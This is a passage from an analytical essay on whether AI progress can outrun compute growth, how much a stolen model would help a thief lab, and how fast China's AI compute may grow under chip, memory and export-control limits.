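If the condition for an explosion holds, stolen software can have a growth effect without any new chips. Take the case that Ord analyzes, in which AI does all the research and research effort is A × K, with no shortage of compute for experiments. The Jones equation then gives

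g_A = c · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

This example assumes that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, so λ/β is 1.67, within the range that Chan and colleagues cite. The leader's efficiency is growing tenfold a year. The thief has a tenth of the leader's chips, and its methods are a tenth as efficient until it steals all of the leader's methods. Neither side gets any more chips. The table sets the leader's efficiency on the day of the theft to 1.

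| Months since theft | Thief without the theft | Thief with the theft | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 18 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 354 |

The theft makes the thief's methods 10 times as efficient at first. After 18 months, they are 16 times as efficient as they would have been without the theft. Cutting off the thief's supply of new chips would not stop the acceleration.

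But the leader accelerates too, and it has ten times as many chips. Both start from the same methods and follow the same path, but each improvement takes the thief 10^λ, or about 3.2, times as long. The thief needs more than three years to make the 22-fold gain that the leader makes in one, and would need ten years if λ were 1. After 18 months, the leader's methods are about 100 times as efficient as the thief's. With ten times the chips as well, the leader has about 1,000 times as much effective compute.

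An explosion would therefore make the theft more valuable to the thief, but the thief would still fall behind the leader unless it stole again, matched the leader's chips, or benefited from a pause in the leader's research.

The growth shown in the table cannot continue for long, because the equation makes the leader's efficiency infinite after about 26 months. If experiments became the bottleneck, the thief's maximum research effort would be lower than the leader's because it has less compute for experiments. If software had a maximum efficiency, the leader would reach it first, but the thief could eventually reach it too. The leader's remaining advantage would then be its tenfold lead in chips.

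## Is AI progress already running ahead of compute growth?

By some measures, progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up in 2026, and both companies have published data on it. The data might show whether better methods are already outpacing compute growth, which can't be determined from equations alone. But both labs' compute was also growing fast, so a measurement shows progress without compute growth only if it holds compute fixed, or at least counts all the compute used for training, experiments and AI researchers.

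### What log-perplexity measures

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then train the resulting "base model" further, largely with reinforcement learning, to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the base model predicts text it has not seen.

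Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 10 percent, the loss would be 2.3. Log-perplexity is the average loss over all the tokens in a test text. Lower is better, but it cannot reach zero because nobody can predict every word another person will write.

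OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which they cannot have memorized. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who consider this the best such test they have. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the results public. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37 percent chance, GPT-4 40 percent, and the recent model 47 percent.

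### A sharp break in February 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the scores of the 13 base models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

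Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that base models barely improved during the slow period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, about as large as the whole decline along the first line.

Part of this pattern could come from how loss is measured. GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens were 10 percent longer on average, an equally good model would have about 10 percent more loss per token, which could hide nearly three years of modest improvement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

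Ord has also pointed out that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this in models with public weights, whose log-perplexities on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly.

### Faster than what?

If loss falls seven times as fast, effective compute is not necessarily growing seven times as fast, because the relationship between the two depends on how much of the loss a model could still remove.

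This rough estimate assumes that loss above an unavoidable minimum is proportional to C^(−0.093), where C is effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this exponent to small Transformers trained on other text. The minimum for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table shows results for three possible values. The typical log-perplexity is set at 0.92 before the break and 0.84 after it.

| Assumed minimum loss | Yearly growth of effective compute before the break | Yearly growth since |
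|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1.3 | ×7 |
| 0.3 | ×1.5 | ×22 |
| 0.5 | ×1.8 | ×140 |

Across the industry, training compute for frontier models grew fivefold a year. If efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute should have grown 15-fold a year. In every row, the effective compute of OpenAI's base models grew far more slowly than that before 2026. Even with a minimum of 0.5, it grew only about fourfold a year on average over the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. For the average to reach 15-fold, the minimum would have to be about 0.65, just below the range of 0.68 to 0.70 that OpenAI expects to reach next.

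On these assumptions, OpenAI's fast progress in 2026 may only have made up for the slow years before it.

### Two years of research applied at once

A simple explanation for such a delay comes from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud in much the same terms. Spud dates from about March 2026, around the time of the break in METR's chart, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. The largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time for at least one larger run on chips it already had.

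Other evidence fits this, including Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out much later. So OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in early 2025 by using more compute.

A backlog, like a theft, produces a jump but no lasting change in the growth rate. The backlog explanation leaves open how much of the jump came from chips and how much from methods. OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods during the two slow years, and those improvements showed up in the loss only when the company trained a large model with them. gw treats the backlog as the default explanation but does not claim that it is certainly true.

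The most useful missing number is each model's training compute, which Raschka would like to see on the chart's horizontal axis. If all 13 models lay on one smooth curve, larger runs would explain the decline. If the newer models lay well below the older models' curve, better methods or data would explain the difference. OpenAI would also need to train a model with its old methods at the new scale, since some methods help more in larger runs. None of this would measure the experimental compute used to find the new methods.

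In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The backlog explanation would predict this for a lab that had not stopped scaling. The two companies use different test texts, so their loss values are not directly comparable.

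### Better models with the same loss

Log-perplexity misses much recent progress because reinforcement learning does not affect it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress.

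The reverse also seems to happen. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that reasons effectively over many tokens can score higher without predicting the next token any better. METR's hypothesis is that the balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models, so a burst of progress in one need not appear in a test that rewards both.

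Ivanov measured how fast capability grows at a fixed loss (log-perplexity), using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. At the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) therefore came from something other than better text prediction.

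Neither comparison holds compute fixed. Reinforcement learning uses compute on every attempt at a problem, and reasoning models use more compute to answer a question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Labs were using more reinforcement learning and giving models more inference compute during the same period, so the data cannot separate their effects. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which was built from a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

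### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence that AI progress has outpaced training compute is METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

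The size of the acceleration is less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump. The unreleased models make a sustained acceleration more plausible and bring the estimate to about 1.9. Outsiders cannot check the central argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considers most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

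Doubling the pace of AI progress through better general-purpose methods alone would be extraordinary. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability index, and Anthropic's effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year, fivefold from training compute and threefold from efficiency. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold a year (15² ÷ 5) to double the pace of progress. Reaching 1.4 times the old pace would require about ninefold growth in efficiency, and reaching 1.1 times would require only about fourfold.

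Growth of 45-fold is near the top of the wide range that Epoch AI considers possible for the industry. Reinforcement learning may account for some of the gap by improving models especially on the tasks that benchmarks cover. Most of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, offers a related explanation. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. If AI coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

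Another possibility is that one unusually large model accounts for part of the change. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) noted that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's own index in only two months. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large and required a jump in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR later had access to Anthropic's actual compute figures, so its conclusion is stronger than an inference from prices. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits METR's published data well.

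Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the result as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra research labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The result is not evidence against a ceiling on progress at several times today's pace, because Anthropic would not have reached it yet. Davidson also notes that faster growth in hiring or experimental compute could explain some of the acceleration.

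Growth in inference compute could also explain faster AI progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI assistance needs chips too. A lab whose engineers run ten times as many coding agents has increased its research compute, even if it trains its models on the same number of chips.

### From twofold to tenfold a year

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that they could support either side. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining had become about three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's best guess for today's models is tenfold a year. The estimates measure different things, and some of the gap between them may come from compute that they do not count.

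Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, held training compute fixed. They trained small models, using up to 10^19 operations, with every combination of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

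They warn against concluding that model design matters little. They think it helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, for instance by preventing a run from breaking down on a huge number of chips. Their measure leaves out that benefit, and an actor whose compute did not grow would not receive it.

In a public contest that also keeps the hardware fixed, participants try to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. METR's note *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* shows that training became 31 times as fast from May 2024 to March 2026. That is about 6.5-fold a year, though training time also falls when programmers keep the chips busier without reducing the amount of computing. The final runs used no more chips than before, but nobody counted the compute used in failed attempts. METR also cautions that a model with 124 million weights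 may be a poor guide to frontier training.

| Estimate | What developers had to achieve | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | A set score on easy tests, in small runs | ×1.9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's skill at predicting text | ×2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | A set skill at predicting text, at various scales | about ×3 |
| NanoGPT contest, 2024–2026 | A set loss, in the shortest time on eight chips | ×6.5 |
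| Epoch AI, 2026 | The capability of today's models after all training | ×10 |

The first figure includes little hidden gain from training compute, because every comparison used the same amount. Ho and colleagues, however, compared models of very different sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues later attributed most of the gain Ho's team had found to methods that work best in large runs. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold in small runs, more than half of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, depends on growing compute.

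The tenfold figure includes the later stages of training, where labs have increased compute fastest. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for pretraining in both of two years, but raises later training from 5 units to 100. Its total compute nearly doubles, so an estimate that counted only pretraining would show a tenfold gain in efficiency when the true gain was about fivefold. Labs also use models to write training data, which takes compute that may not appear in the total for the final model.

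The falling cost of a fixed level of performance has the same problem. Tadepalli's figures for the cost of reaching a set score on a science test imply an improvement of about threefold a year. This matters a great deal to a thief with a fixed supply of chips, who can run more AI researchers on them as the cost falls. But part of the saving comes from using more compute in training. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as would be best for training alone, because a smaller model with more training takes less compute to run. A thief that steals the weights gets this benefit without the extra training compute, but a lab that trains its own successor model needs it.

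### How much of the acceleration did labs buy?

The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI cannot continue for long. No share can exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. If it is now 20 percent, it can grow only fivefold more, and that would leave no research compute for experiments.

The increase in AI labor may therefore be weak evidence of how fast progress would be without new compute. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive, because contributors now merge eight times as much code a day. Some of that gain comes from better models and some from running far more of them. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could get the second part only once, by taking compute from other work.

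Higher productivity also speeds up progress less than proportionally. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that researchers who were 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research needs other inputs, especially compute. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace.

Recent prices are some evidence that better software has made chips more valuable. Todd reports that the price of computing had been falling by around 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. He would expect this pattern if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, although a temporary surge in demand for coding tools could also explain it.

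These measurements show that frontier progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, which the proportional rule does not predict. But they all come from labs that were rapidly adding chips, so they do not show that progress would continue if total compute stopped growing.

### What each account predicts for 2027 and 2028

If compute sets the pace of AI progress, the recent acceleration should fade as labs run out of compute to shift into reinforcement learning and coding agents. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's measurements of task length, predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. It estimates that task length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months. If growth in training and experimental compute then slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to about six months under the proportional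 rule. The full slowdown would take time to appear because labs would still be applying earlier methods to new models.

If better algorithms are now the main driver of AI progress, the length of tasks AI can complete should keep doubling every 3.5 months or faster, even as compute growth slows. Pachocki expects that AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Labs would then need less compute to reach each new level of capability, and the savings should grow each year.

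Log-perplexity alone may not distinguish between the two accounts. At the recent pace, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months. But under the earlier assumptions with a minimum loss of 0.3, ordinary 15-fold growth in effective compute would produce the same drop in seven to nine months. If compute growth halved and efficiency growth slowed in proportion, the drop would take 12 to 16 months. A fast decline in 2027 would be strong evidence for the algorithmic explanation only if OpenAI also showed that its training and research compute had not surged.

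Comparing labs could be more revealing. If progress depends mainly on compute, a lab whose chip supply grows slowly should fall steadily further behind, even after it adopts the leader's methods. If progress depends mainly on better algorithms, and AI researchers can find them with few experiments, that lab could keep improving quickly on the chips it has.

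## How fast can a thief's usable compute grow?

The earlier comparison of a thief with the leader assumed the thief's compute grows 2.2-fold a year. Analysts have studied China more closely than any other potential thief, and their figures for its AI compute imply growth of about 1.4-fold to 2.8-fold a year. The difference depends mostly on the supply of memory chips and on how well the United States enforces its export controls.

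### How much AI compute does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies had obtained by early 2026 through every known route. It measures them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by an Nvidia H100's.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
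| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million is about 14 percent of a world stock of 20 million. Without the rented chips, which mostly belong to foreign companies, the share is 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's 10 percent estimate for China. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from the compute that China's AI workloads need and also arrived at 2.8 million, though its author warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

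A later estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is higher. The institute put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which would be 1.9-fold growth. If the world's stock has grown 2.6-fold a year since the end of 2025, it had reached about 44 million by October, and China's share was about a tenth.

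China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity at the end of June 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s.

Growth may already have slowed. Another agency reported 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). An increase from that to 2,185 exaflops in six months is only 1.9-fold a year, although the two agencies may count differently.

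### The largest Chinese site and the largest American one

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the size of one of China's largest AI data centers from satellite images. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built it at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The type, size and number of the cooling units on the roofs suggest that four buildings can supply their computers with 286 megawatts. Three of the four appear to be running.

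Cottier and Bye estimated which chips the site holds by assuming that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. On that basis, the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

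### What limits China's own chips?

Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The detailed report behind this summary, also from Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000.

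The gap begins with chip design. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is rated nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach 17.5-fold in 2027.

Huawei's designers have to work around limits in the next step, fabrication. Export controls keep the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

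Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that makes 70 percent of small phone chips correctly would make only 12 percent of the largest AI chips correctly. At the same defect density, it would make about 18 percent of the 910C's pieces of silicon correctly. Huawei used smaller pieces in the 950, which would raise the share to about 35 percent. These figures are illustrative and are not SMIC's actual yields.

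High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit. It consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million of these stacks before American controls took effect around the start of 2025, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 will use HBM made in China, half will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on the stockpile or on smuggling.

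SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI, which uses these estimates in its model, calculates that even then Huawei could produce only about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

The comparison with Huawei's own output in 2026 matters more for the thief's growth rate. Huawei is already making 880,000 H100-equivalents a year with the help of the stockpile, so a million in 2028 would be only a small increase. If a country had a stock of 4.6 million and added a million every year, its stock would grow by 22 percent in the first year, 18 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third. Other Chinese companies would add some chips, but the growth rate would still fall each year if total output stayed the same.

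Huawei is strong in networking and compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, with 8,192 in the system due at the end of 2026 compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But all 72 of Nvidia's chips can exchange data at full speed at once, while distant chips in Huawei's system share links that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the system. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes a planned version with 15,488 chips.

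Software adds to the difficulty. Developers have spent years adapting their programs to Nvidia's software, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly, because Chinese labs that are short of Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report its faults.

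Buildings and power constrain China much less than chips do. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports over 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. China has over 40 percent as much capacity as the United States, a far higher ratio than for AI chips, though many of these data centers are not used for AI. The Chinese government also has a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers that would run mostly on Chinese chips (Udinmwen, 2026, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*).

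*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. Plentiful electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for a lack of chips.

### Licensed imports and smuggling

In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of the A100, which was Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed, and the US government banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1.5 million of them before the United States stopped sales in April 2025.

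In January 2026, the government began to consider applications to export a much stronger chip, the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would have more than doubled the stock ChinaTalk counted.

This route had largely closed by the end of the year. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was halting all sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips to make companies buy Chinese ones, according to press reports summarized in Parekh (2026, *AI*).

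Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of Epoch AI's total for China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000.

A single case can change such estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

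### Renting chips abroad

A crackdown on smuggling in late 2025 pushed Chinese labs toward renting, which was legal. Moonshot accessed most of its Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and these chips were vital to training Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information, cited by Parekh.

On November 19, 2026, a US rule restricting such rentals took effect. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Linked data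 centers count as one. About 760 H100s reach the threshold, so the rule applies to clusters far smaller than those that train frontier models.

Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government may penalize countries that tolerate evasion. The same rule scrapped a Biden-era export classification for model weights, so compute is now the main target of American controls.

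The forecast of 8.8 million H100-equivalents for 2027 was made before the rule and includes growth in rented compute from 1 million to 2.8 million. If rented compute stays at 1 million, China's total will reach 7 million, and growth will be 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. If Chinese companies lose all their rented chips and find no replacements, the total will be 6 million, or 1.3-fold growth. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, but labs may still be able to rent through intermediaries, and the government could grant licenses.

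### Which of these chips can train a frontier model?

Counting chips by arithmetic speed can make a thief's position look better or worse than it is. A chip running a finished model has to read the weights from memory repeatedly, so its memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory, matches the H100 in memory speed, though its arithmetic is only half as fast. Epoch AI assumes it costs about half as much as a B300, which would give the two chips about the same memory speed per dollar. The H20 also counts for little in H100-equivalents but runs models well.

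Chinese chips already run some AI models. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to produce most of its tokens. But ServerNews reports that MiniMax now runs its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and that Huawei says its Atlas 950 system, which connects thousands of AI chips, is already in large-scale commercial use. A thief could probably run a stolen model on the same chips after some work to adapt the software.

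The evidence that Chinese chips can train a frontier model is weaker. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Kimi K3 shows that a Chinese lab can train a very large model on rented Nvidia chips, which counts against ChinaTalk's view that delays in sending data abroad probably make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs.

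DeepSeek reportedly plans to put 160,000 Ascend 950DTs into a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Together they would provide about as much compute as 80,000 H100s, or roughly as much as Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 chips of this type in 2026, so the plan would take about half of that supply.

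A site this size is large by the standards of a few years ago. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. If these were A100s, they matched the computing power of about 8,000 H100s, a tenth of Horinger's capacity. But frontier training runs have grown fivefold a year, and the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. That is more than twice the 7.2-fold advantage in the earlier example, which compared national totals.

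Some of China's chips also sit idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that China is short of advanced computing capacity while weaker chips are underused. The causes include incompatible software and poor matching of supply with demand. Better management could therefore give China a one-time increase in usable compute without new chips.

### Smaller states and criminal groups

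A smaller state has no company like Huawei or CXMT, so all its AI compute comes from imports, smuggling and rental. Its stock can double with one large purchase, then stop growing when a supplier or government cuts it off. The new American rule also covers other countries under an arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

A criminal group is unlikely to train a successor to a stolen model, but it may not need many chips to run the stolen model itself. The sixteen B300s that held Kimi K3 in the earlier example are equivalent to only about 40 H100s, far below the licensing threshold. How fast the group's compute grew would depend mainly on its money and its ability to hide who is renting the chips.

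### Will the gap widen or narrow?

If forecasts for 2027 are right, the gap will widen. If China reaches 8.8 million H100-equivalents and the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, China's share will fall from about 10 percent to 6.5 percent at the end of 2027. Smuggling more memory would help China, but not enough to reverse the trend. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

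The best case for a narrowing gap is a rapid expansion of Chinese memory production after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Its output would have to grow about fourfold a year from a million in 2028, which is faster than the world's stock is growing now. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow between 2028 and 2030, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

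Huawei also now expects to release its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews. From 2030, it plans to stack layers of processor circuits in its AI chips, which would let it fit more transistors in each chip without the machines it cannot buy. Nvidia is likely to start doing this two years earlier, with denser layers.

Some optimistic figures are poor evidence about AI compute. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that the Chinese academician Wu Hequan expects that share to rise from 21 percent to 30 percent by 2030, but this includes ordinary computing. Analysts also expect Chinese companies to supply 90 percent of the country's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, but if imports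 stopped, their share would rise even if they made no more chips than today.

American policy could raise or lower the forecasts. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers two scenarios, a deal with China and strict enforcement of the controls, and expects an outcome between them.

The table gives three growth rates for China's compute, assuming a stolen model doesn't help make chips. The low rate comes from the government's target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030, four times the total in July 2026. Governments often set targets they can beat, but growth would be close to this rate if China lost its rented chips. The high rate continues the growth of the year to June 2026. Huawei could still draw on stockpiled memory that year, so the rate will be hard to sustain without imports. The 2.2-fold rate in the earlier example lies between the middle and high rates. A single Chinese lab's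 compute could grow faster than the country's for some years if the lab took a larger share of China's chips, as OpenAI has done with the world's.

The last column assumes that China starts with 10 percent of the world's AI compute and that the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year.

| Case | Yearly growth | Source of the figures | China's share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ×1.4 | Chinese government target for 2030, from ServerNews | 1.5% |
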